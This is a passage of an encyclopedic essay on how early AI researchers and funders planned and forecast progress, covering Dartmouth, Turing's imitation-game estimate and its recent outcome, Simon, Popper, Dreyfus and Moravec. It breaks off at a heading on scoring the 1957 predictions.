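# Predictability and planning of scientific progress in early artificial intelligence research

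## The early field and its three expectations

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with building machines that have abilities people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. It became a research field in the United States in the mid-1950s, a few years after the first stored-program computers came into use. From then until the early 1990s, AI researchers and the agencies that funded them repeatedly predicted when the field would reach particular goals and planned programmes to reach them.

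The field was small, and its main American centres, according to the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, *Funding a Revolution* (1999), were the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, Stanford University and, from 1966, the nearby Stanford Research Institute. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, both mathematicians, started the MIT group in 1957. The leading figures at Carnegie were Allen Newell, a mathematician, and Herbert Simon, who came from political science and economics. IBM and Bell Laboratories also helped start the field, but IBM became less interested around 1960.

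Computers were scarce. Newell and Simon ran their first programs on the Johnniac, which the US Air Force paid for at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. A decade later MIT researchers shared a single large IBM computer through Project MAC, which recorded about 350 users and just over 3,000 hours of charged machine time in the year to July 1967. That is less than nine hours a person, although the AI group also had a smaller computer, a PDP-6.

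Early funding came in small sums from a private foundation, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research. McCarthy and Minsky began at MIT on a spoken promise of "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". Funding grew from 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. The National Research Council notes that Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. After 1969, when Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research of direct military use, ARPA's managers wanted more reports and more tangible results. The chronology below draws mainly on the National Research Council's history and on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), which describes the period as a cycle of optimism and disappointment.

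| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Claude Shannon publishes two papers on chess-playing computers; Alan Turing estimates when machines will pass for people in conversation |
| 1956 | Researchers meet at Dartmouth College; Newell and Simon present the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program |
| 1962 | ARPA becomes the main American funder |
| 1966 | An official US review criticises machine translation; MIT runs its Summer Vision Project |
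| 1971 | ARPA starts a five-year plan for speech understanding |
| 1973 | James Lighthill's review of British AI appears |
| Early 1980s | Companies take up expert systems, programs built on specialists' rules; Japan and the United States start large national programmes |
| Late 1980s | Enthusiasm and funding fall |
| 1993 | The American programme, Strategic Computing, ends |

### What people expected

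Three expectations were common in these decades. The first was that discoveries could be scheduled, so that if a sponsor committed the right people and enough money for a fixed period, they would find the missing idea within it. The second was that learning and discovery could be automated, with machines acquiring knowledge, and even finding new results, without a person writing in every rule. The third was that researchers could forecast roughly when a given ability would arrive. One of these beliefs can be true when another is false. For example, an astronomer can forecast an eclipse but can't make it happen sooner, and a laboratory can meet this year's target without knowing when machines will match people.

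Testing them requires distinguishing three terms. A *forecast* is a statement that something will happen by a date, whoever brings it about. Simon made one in 1960 when he wrote, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A *plan* commits people, money and time to achieving a result by a date. The Dartmouth meeting's organisers made one when they asked for ten men and two months. A *performance specification* is a measurable target that the parties set before the work starts. In 1971 ARPA's advisers called for a system that could handle 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. The manager in charge, Lawrence Roberts, had wanted 10,000 words spoken by anyone.

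The difference between a plan, a forecast and a specification matters when something goes wrong, because only a specification defines success in advance. Even with a specification, the parties have to agree on how to run the test. A team can follow its plan exactly and find nothing, and a forecast can come true through the work of people who never heard of it.

### The Dartmouth proposal

All three expectations appear in the document that gave the field its name, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). In it, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon of Bell Laboratories, and Nathaniel Rochester, who ran information research at IBM, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. They gave a total budget of $13,500, although the items they listed add up to $13,000.

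"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This conjecture implies no schedule, since it could be true whether success took one year or three hundred. The proposal separately claimed that a carefully selected group working together for a summer could make a significant advance on one or more of four problems: using language, forming abstractions, solving problems then reserved for humans, and self-improvement.

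In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) explained the choice of a summer project by recalling a RAND summer study on some defence topic. He had heard that people judged it a success, and thought that several people working full time on AI might do as well. The essay *AI prediction case study 1* sets a fair standard for such cases, which is to judge them by what people could have known at the time. Even by that standard, the analogy was weak. The proposers planned to make an advance on language, for example, but conceded that nobody had formulated their central idea very precisely or worked out examples.

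The document gives more space to the hope of automating discovery. McCarthy and colleagues thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that some schemes for this already deserved further study. They also conjectured that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by including some randomness, which intuition must guide if it is to be efficient. They called this conjecture "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete".

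Rochester developed this idea further in his personal statement. He argued that a culture gives its members rules for solving familiar problems, but that these rules are slightly wrong for an unsolved scientific problem. Every reasonable action therefore fails, and the solver needs a hunch, "something unexpected but not altogether reasonable". He did not think blind chance would supply one. If a programmer made a computer execute a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps, he expected chaos and then a halt. He saw two ways forward, either to find out how the brain produces hunches or to pick a class of problems that demand originality and try to write a program for them. Either would probably succeed eventually, he wrote, but it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take".

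That remark suggests he did not think progress could be dated, and forecasting is the weakest of the three expectations in the proposal. The only dates given concern the proposers' own next steps. Minsky hoped to have a model of a learning machine nearly ready for programming by the summer of 1956, while Rochester thought it too early to predict what stage he would have reached. The group did, however, take a position on the main cause of delay. Existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of them. If so, there was no point in waiting for better hardware, which made a summer of hard thinking look sensible. It also made forecasting harder, because one can plot and extrapolate the speed and memory of computers, but nobody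 had a comparable curve for ideas about programming.

### Search and the combinatorial explosion

One item in the proposal raised a difficulty that troubled the field for decades. If a machine can check whether an answer to a problem is right, it can in theory solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. McCarthy and colleagues called this inefficient and wanted a theory of how much calculation a problem requires.

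A small example shows the scale. Suppose a puzzle offers ten choices at each step and takes ten steps to solve. The number of possible sequences is

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

A computer that checks a thousand sequences a second needs ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to go through them. A twenty-step puzzle of the same kind has 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster would need about three million years to check them. This exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger is called the *combinatorial explosion*. Faster machines help little, because a tenfold gain in speed lets a search of this kind cover only one more step in the same time.

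The early field's main answer was *heuristic search*. The program still generates possible steps, but it uses a heuristic, a rule of thumb that is usually right, to choose which ones to pursue. If the heuristic cuts ten choices to two at each step, the ten-step puzzle has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and the slower computer finishes in about a second. The growth is still exponential, though with a smaller base, so a twenty-step puzzle takes some 17 minutes and a thirty-step puzzle about 12 days. If the heuristic discards the correct step, the program will never find the solution. A researcher whose program solved ten-step puzzles in a second had good reason to be excited, but very little basis for predicting when it would solve harder ones.

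### The summer of 1956

The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500, a little over half of what the organisers had asked for. Its officer Robert Morison called this "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Grace Solomonoff, is the fullest account of the meeting. It draws on the notes of her husband Ray and of another participant, Trenchard More. The meeting ran from about 18 June to 17 August. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, and between three and about eight people attended each day.

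Search came up repeatedly. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rearranged its own connections until it became stable. More recorded that its solving time rose exponentially with the number of units. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up the search. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about taking up chess as a common project. Minsky was strongly against it, others were lukewarm, and the engineer Julian Bigelow was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. The group never settled on a joint project.

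The summer did produce ideas that individuals took home. Minsky suggested a program for plane geometry that would try to prove only statements that were true in a diagram, which removes many useless branches from the search. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working geometry prover by 1959. McCarthy liked the way Newell and Simon represented information as lists but disliked their programming language. By the autumn of 1958 he had started on his own, Lisp, which became a standard tool of the field. He also thought of alpha-beta pruning, in which a chess program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than another it has already examined. He recommended the method to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM, but Bernstein was not convinced.

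Fifty years later, McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that the participants had not worked collectively for two months as planned. He attributed this partly to the foundation giving only half the money, but mainly to the participants all having their own research agendas and not being "much deflected from them". The money is the less convincing reason, since in 1987 McCarthy had doubted that the group even spent all of the $7,500. His hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI "was not realized", and in 2006 he thought one still required new ideas. He credited the meeting chiefly with establishing AI as a branch of science, which inspired many people to pursue it in their own ways.

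### The Summer Vision Project

Ten years after Dartmouth, MIT's AI group made another summer plan, this time with a clear division of labour. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo dated 7 July, proposed using the group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, chose the task partly because people could work on parts of it independently while still contributing to one system.

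He listed ten pieces and named the people responsible for each. The program would use the light intensities that an electronic camera measured through colour filters to compute properties of surfaces, such as colour and texture. It would then join neighbouring points with constant properties into regions, trace each region's boundary, and cut the boundary into lines and curves. It would compare the result with stored models. A cylinder, for example, shows one face with a smooth convex outline and another bounded by two parallel lines and two parallel curves.

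The deadlines were short. In July the system was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, each face in a uniform colour or texture, against a plain background. The first priority for August was to handle the same kinds of object with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, followed by tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. Even this careful plan lacked a performance specification, since Papert gave no error rate or number of scenes.

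The project later became a standard joke about AI researchers who thought a student could solve vision in a summer. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, calls that only partly true. He had heard Minsky tell a class that the group was less naive than the story suggests, that the goal was specific and limited, and that they put the undergraduate Gerald Sussman in charge to get a fresh perspective. The memo's July goal fits Minsky's account, but its August goal fits less well, since the workers were to move from toy blocks to everyday objects in a matter of weeks. They did have earlier work to draw on, as Project MAC had reported experiments with vision and a mechanical arm, and a program for recognising brick-shaped solids, the year before.

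Some of the planned parts were built. Papert had assigned Leslie Lamport the record of regions found so far. Lamport later posted the memo *Summer Vision Programs*, which appears to describe the code he wrote that summer, and commented that it is "of no technical interest". The contents list of Project MAC's next annual report includes a vision laboratory, theoretical work on pattern recognition and "A Primitive Recognizer of Figures in a Scene". *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the group's work on computer vision in detail three years after the August deadline.

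## Arguments for and against predicting discovery

Both summer plans fell short, but two cases can't settle whether anyone could have planned such discoveries or predicted when they would come. Mathematicians, philosophers and scientists argued about the general question throughout the period. Alan Turing tried to calculate how much work an intelligent machine would take, and Herbert Simon argued that discovery is an ordinary kind of problem solving. On the other side, Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, Michael Polanyi argued that nobody can direct research centrally, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI's early successes were poor evidence of how far the field still had to go.

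### Turing's labour estimate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and must decide which is the person. Turing concluded that the problem of building a machine that played well was "mainly one of programming".

His reasoning started from storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing inclined to the lower values, thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction, and wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹. That is half the figure he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Speed did not worry him, because parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. What remained was the writing.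 Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, or 50 instructions on the Manchester computer, where each instruction took up 20 digits. The total is therefore

10⁹ digits ÷ 1,000 digits per worker per day = 1,000,000 worker-days.

Turing wrote that about sixty workers "might accomplish the job, if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". To finish in fifty years, each of them would have to work 333 days a year. At a more normal 250 days, the team would need 80 people.

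Turing's arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the size of the program, which he had guessed. The same sixty people would finish in under six months at 10⁷ digits, a capacity he thought practicable with 1950 techniques, but would need 5,000 years at 10¹¹. He also assumed that sixty people write sixty times as much as one. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

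A more basic problem is that the calculation covers only the time people would need to write down 10⁹ digits once they knew which digits to write, and in 1950 nobody knew. Only the remark about the wastepaper basket alludes to the research needed to find out. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Turing must have learned from his work with an early computer, the Pilot ACE, how much programmers throw away.

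Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The experimenter would see how well one "child machine" learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. Rewards and punishments alone can't convey more information than their total number, so the teacher would also need a language for giving the machine instructions. Muggleton thinks Turing compared three approaches and recommended the third: programming by hand, learning from a blank start, and learning that builds on logic, probability and existing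 knowledge.

The child machine reduces the amount of work but makes it harder to schedule. A manager can divide 10⁹ digits among sixty people but can't predict how many child machines an experimenter will have to try before finding a good one. Turing did not expect the first attempt to succeed. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

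### The forecast for 2000 and its outcome

In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He presented this as a conjecture, and argued that conjectures do no harm if the writer labels them clearly, and that they suggest useful lines of research.

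Turing's forecast was precise by the standards of the time, with a date, a measure and a threshold. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues point out in *Who are you?* (2026) that the 70% figure belongs only to the forecast. Turing's criterion for the game itself was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man impersonates a woman. He was more cautious about a harder version with no questions barred. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance at that version.

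The storage Turing predicted was available on time, since an ordinary personal computer could hold 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, by 2000. The conversational ability he predicted took longer and came from large language models, programs that learn to produce text from the statistics of very large amounts of writing. The first results came from a simplified game in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, with one particular set of instructions, persuaded people it was human about half the time over 855 games. A randomised follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), reported 54%. Turing's own version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person.

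*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reported the first passes in that three-party version. The interrogators were 126 students and 158 people from an online recruitment service. Each exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. Some models received only brief instructions and background information, while others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators correctly picked the person, so a figure of 70% or less meets Turing's forecast.

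| Machine | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |

With a persona, both leading models met the forecast easily, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Without a persona, the same models narrowly missed it with students. Among the online participants, ELIZA came within three points of the 70% threshold, which suggests that the threshold is not very demanding. Some people chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added fifteen-minute games. Interrogators picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of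 the time and ELIZA 17%.

Turing's forecast for 2000 was about 25 years too early. His 1952 estimate was too late by a similar margin, if games of five to fifteen minutes with untrained interrogators count as the test he had in mind then. He correctly predicted that hand-programming would be too slow and that a machine would have to learn, but he underestimated the size of the program. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each occupy about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, or 6,500 times his figure, although a smaller program might also pass.

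### Discovery as search

Turing had left open how anyone would find the right program. Simon answered that people find new ideas the way they solve puzzles, which directly contradicted Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper wrote that the act of conceiving a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor be susceptible to it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces this view to a distinction between the context of discovery, in which somebody has an idea, and the context of justification, in which people evaluate it. If ideas come from leaps of insight that nobody can regulate, philosophers can set standards only for evaluating them.

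Simon (1977) argued in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, first published in 1973, that discovery does have a logic, by which he meant only standards for telling better methods of discovery from worse ones. In his account, to discover a law is to find a pattern that describes a set of data more briefly than the data themselves. Finding a pattern takes a search, and some search methods need far less effort than others, so some methods of discovery are better than others. He treated whether the pattern would hold for new data as a separate question and left it to testing.

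He illustrated this with letter sequences such as A B M C D M E F M. One program might generate every possible rule and test each against the sequence. Another might look for letters that recur at regular intervals, find an M in every third place, and then check whether the remaining letters follow the alphabet. The second program will usually finish much sooner because it uses patterns in the sequence to narrow its search.

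Simon's argument is a good reply to Popper's claim that the invention of theories is beyond analysis, but it gives little help with dates. A small puzzle in Turing's 1950 paper shows the gap. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who starts at 51 and works upwards reaches the answer, 81, on the 31st try. Someone who picks numbers at random, without keeping a record, has a 1 in 149 chance each time and will need 149 tries on average. The spread around that average is very wide:

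chance of success within *n* tries = 1 − (148/149)ⁿ.

The method has about a 5% chance of finishing within 8 tries and a 5% chance of needing more than 445. A person who has failed 100 times is no closer to finishing than at the start. Nobody could promise a finishing date, even though the method is completely mechanical and the number of candidates is known. A scientist usually doesn't know how many candidates there are, or whether any of them is right.

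Simon and his colleagues later wrote programs, among them BACON, that found known laws in tables of data. Zytkow and Simon argued in 1988 that the existence of such systems had invalidated the old exclusion of discovery from the philosophy of science. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, objected that these programs had found no new law and so could not properly count as discovery machines. This criticism of the programs is fair, but it doesn't show that a better program couldn't find a new law.

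Downes's criticism in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990) bears more directly on prediction. Simon held that scientists share a common stock of mental processes. Downes asked why, if so, one person makes a discovery and another does not. Simon's earlier work attributed such differences to the environment, but his account of discovery left the environment out. Downes's example was Hans Krebs's discovery of the ornithine cycle, the series of reactions by which the liver makes urea. Krebs's assistant, Kurt Henseleit, did all the experimental work for much of the time, but the program that Simon and Deepak Kulkarni wrote to simulate the discovery had a single reasoner. If a discovery depends on who works with whom and what they happen to have in the laboratory, a sponsor could not predict when it will happen even with a perfect model of one scientist's reasoning.

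### Popper on future knowledge

Popper also had an argument about prediction itself, which is separate from his view that discovery has no logic. He set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to have found the laws of history. In outline it runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
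3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

The step in Popper's argument that matters for AI is his claim that we cannot predict how scientific knowledge will grow. His short defence was that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. He also thought he could prove that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To work out what it will conclude next year, the predictor has to go through the reasoning that leads to that conclusion, so it already has the result.

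Turing wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume people see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it, when in reality somebody has to work them out. He also put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. So even a fully determined process can be impossible to predict in practice.

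Popper's argument works best against forecasts of what a discovery will be. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who took up the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), used the example of somebody in the Stone Age predicting the wheel. To make the prediction, the person has to say what a wheel is, and by then has invented it. But most of the AI forecasts predicted that someone would reach a familiar goal by an unknown method, which involves no contradiction. A person can predict that a computer will be world chess champion within ten years without knowing how the program will work, because everybody already understands what it is to be chess champion.

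Popper's argument weakens the grounds for forecasting when a discovery will be made. If reaching the goal takes ideas that nobody has had, the forecaster can't inspect those ideas to see how many there are or how hard they will be to find. The forecaster has only indirect evidence, such as how long comparable problems took or how fast a measured quantity has been improving. Popper did not rule out using such evidence, and he accepted that social scientists can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. His argument shows that nobody can deduce the date of a discovery from the discovery itself, but it doesn't show whether estimates from past experience are accurate. Testing those estimates requires comparing forecasts with outcomes.

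### Planned and unplanned science

In Britain the argument over prediction was also an argument over who should run science. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, argued for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought the existing system wasted effort because scientists duplicated one another's work and companies kept results secret. He also thought society could direct research towards its needs, as he believed the Soviet Union was doing. Bernal accepted that a plan can't list discoveries in advance. He wanted planners to divide people and money among fields and to revise their plans as results came in.

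Bernal's kind of planning is more modest than the Dartmouth proposal, which promised an advance on a named problem in a single summer. In 1963 Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, compared AI to "scientific wildcatting", the drilling of exploratory oil wells, with many dry holes and a few gushers. An oil company can't say which well will strike oil, but it can decide how many to drill if it knows the success rate in similar ground. Bernal's kind of planning likewise requires only a success rate, whereas planning a particular discovery by a particular date requires knowing which line of research will succeed.

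Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, opposed Bernal from the late 1930s and gave his fullest reply in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared research to a group of people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle, where each piece someone fits changes what the others can do next. Helpers who work in sight of one another can respond at once to every new opening, but if they all wait for instructions from one leader, the group can go no faster than the leader can think. Polanyi concluded that a central authority can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but "cannot shape it", and that scientists should choose their own problems.

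Dartmouth fits Polanyi's jigsaw analogy quite well, since its useful results came from individuals and not from a common project. But the analogy works only if the order in which parts of the picture appear doesn't matter, and it matters a great deal to a sponsor who is paying for a speech recogniser. Polanyi's favourite example also proves less than he thought. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb, which a very large, centrally directed project had been developing in secret for years, exploded a few months later. The example shows how little outsiders may know about a discovery's uses, but it doesn't show that planning is impossible.

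Researchers tried to settle the matter in two American studies by counting the events that led to successful innovations. For Project Hindsight, which published its first results in 1966, the Defense Department traced 20 weapons systems back to about 700 research "events". It classed 91% of these as technology and 9% as science, and only 0.3% of the total as science that nobody had directed towards a use. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then commissioned TRACES (1968), which followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. TRACES attributed about 70% of roughly 340 events to research with no practical mission. Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the investigators looked. Hindsight mostly covered the twenty years or so after 1945, while TRACES went back fifty years or more and found that undirected research peaked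 between twenty and thirty years before the innovation. Each study also supported the kind of research its sponsor paid for. Both studies worked backwards from successes, so neither measured how often planned projects fail, which a sponsor would need to know when planning a new one.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, attacked AI's own expectations most directly in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND. He pointed out that researchers in game playing, problem solving, pattern recognition and language translation had striking early successes and then ran into unexpected difficulty. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already made a similar case about translation. Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common cause. The programs examined possibilities one after another according to explicit rules, and he argued that people often do something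 else.

Dreyfus argued that programmers could not turn some human abilities into a list of rules. A good chess player, for example, notices that one area of the board looks promising before starting to count out any moves, an awareness Dreyfus called "fringe consciousness". People solving a problem also see which features are essential, and people listening to a sentence use the situation to settle what an ambiguous word means. Dreyfus wrote that, by the field's standard of progress, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed to be making progress towards reaching the moon. On easy problems, a program can make up for lacking these human abilities by counting out possibilities, so success there is no evidence that it will cope with hard ones.

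People later named this mistake the first-step fallacy. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that described it as taking a simple program's success for the start of a path to a useful thinking machine. According to the article, people who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion. In the puzzle with ten choices at each step, a program that can search every ten-step sequence can do only one ten-billionth of the work needed to search every twenty-step sequence, though it may seem to be halfway there.

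Still, early success is good evidence of more to come if difficulty grows slowly with the size of the problem. The early researchers had not measured how fast the difficulty grew. Neither had Dreyfus, so he could say that the work would take longer than they expected, but not how much longer.

The replies to Dreyfus were mostly poor. In a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, Seymour Papert mocked a claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus had also reported that a ten-year-old beat an early chess program. In 1967 MIT researchers had him play a newer one, Mac Hack, and he lost. The game was effective publicity and showed that programs were improving at chess. But Dreyfus maintained that he had only been describing the programs of his day, and a win at chess did not address his point about language or ordinary judgement.

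Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers until he read Dreyfus's report. He then judged its criticisms of the methods of the 1960s "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the field had hardly responded to Dreyfus and had often misrepresented him. He admits that he read the report knowing how the next fifty years turned out. He also faults Dreyfus for often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time. Dreyfus was mostly right about hand-written heuristics, but his claims about digital computers were wrong if taken literally. The models that passed the imitation game run on digital computers, and they handle ambiguous conversation well enough for people to take them for human. They learned to do this from examples, without anyone writing out the rules.

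### Hardware or programming

People on both sides of these disputes thought the main obstacle was a lack of methods rather than hardware. Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming, the Dartmouth proposers said much the same when discussing machine capacity, and Dreyfus also criticized the methods. Shannon agreed. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple function, and that such a machine could be very difficult to invent. He thought that if somebody solved this theoretical problem within a few years, the components to build the machine would probably be ready. Two years later he added that even with ten billion circuit elements, his estimate of the number of neurons in the brain, nobody would know how to connect them.

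McCarthy held this view for longer than most. In 1977 he told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He estimated that this would take between five and 500 years, a wide range consistent with a belief that AI still lacked a necessary idea.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had worked at McCarthy's laboratory in Stanford, argued the reverse from the mid-1970s. He thought AI had stalled because its computers were far too weak, and that good programs would follow once the machines were powerful enough. This made forecasting much easier, since the price of computing had been falling steadily for decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the work of the human retina. He took the whole brain to be equivalent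 to about 10,000 retinas, which gives

10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ calculations per second.

Extending the price trend, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Some of the evidence that people used against this position supports it. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading AI researcher, complained that expert systems relied on 20-year-old programming techniques that had merely become practical as computers got cheaper. They wanted breakthroughs in programming. But if a technique that was useless in 1964 had become profitable by 1984 only because the price of computing fell, then hardware had been its obstacle.

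The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. Japan's Earth Simulator, a far more expensive machine than the one he had in mind, passed 10¹³ calculations a second in 2002, and by 2017 Nvidia was selling a $699 graphics card that could do the same. No program passed the three-party imitation game on the Earth Simulator or any other machine of its time. Programs that passed it in 2025 depended on a new neural network design, the transformer, and on far more computing than researchers could have afforded in 1988. Moravec's method therefore predicted the hardware fairly well but could not predict when the transformer would be invented.

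## The dated forecasts of 1957 to 1970 and their outcomes

Moravec could extrapolate a price trend, but the forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s had no such trend and mostly judged from a handful of new programs how soon further advances would follow. Simon and Newell made the best-known forecast on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon delivered the address, which was their joint work, and the society's journal printed it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Their listeners used mathematics to help organisations make decisions, such as how to schedule a factory.

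### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell predicted that four things would happen within ten years:

- A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in mathematics.
- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most psychological theories would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

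Simon and Newell reasoned that operations research could handle only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known, practical method. Most problems that senior executives face are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, not numbers. Simon and Newell thought heuristic programs would soon handle these problems too.

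The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the evidence they offered. One program had learned to distinguish the letter O from the letter A, and their own Logic Theorist found proofs in logic. A manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications. Other programs played draughts fairly well or chess at a basic level, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

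The examples showed that programs could begin several different tasks, but not how fast any program was improving, which a ten-year forecast needs. Simon and Newell said they were also relying on the speed of research, but the Logic Theorist was less than two years old and they gave no measurements. Some of the confidence about chess came from a wider belief about intelligence. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers thought anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour.

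Richard Bellman, a RAND mathematician known for a method of solving decision problems in stages, objected in a letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). He jokingly offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was "Never make negative predictions." One working machine can refute the claim that machines will never do something, but someone who predicts that they will can always ask for more time. This is a fair criticism of one remark in the address, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but not of the four predictions, which anyone could check in November 1967.

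Bellman also disliked the vocabulary. In a passage that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he called it irresponsible to write of machines "that think, that learn, and that create" without carefully stating what the words meant. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell took him to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge. On the vocabulary, they replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". That answer was clear but made the predictions no easier to score, because people disagree about which human work is creative or important.

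### Scoring the predictions

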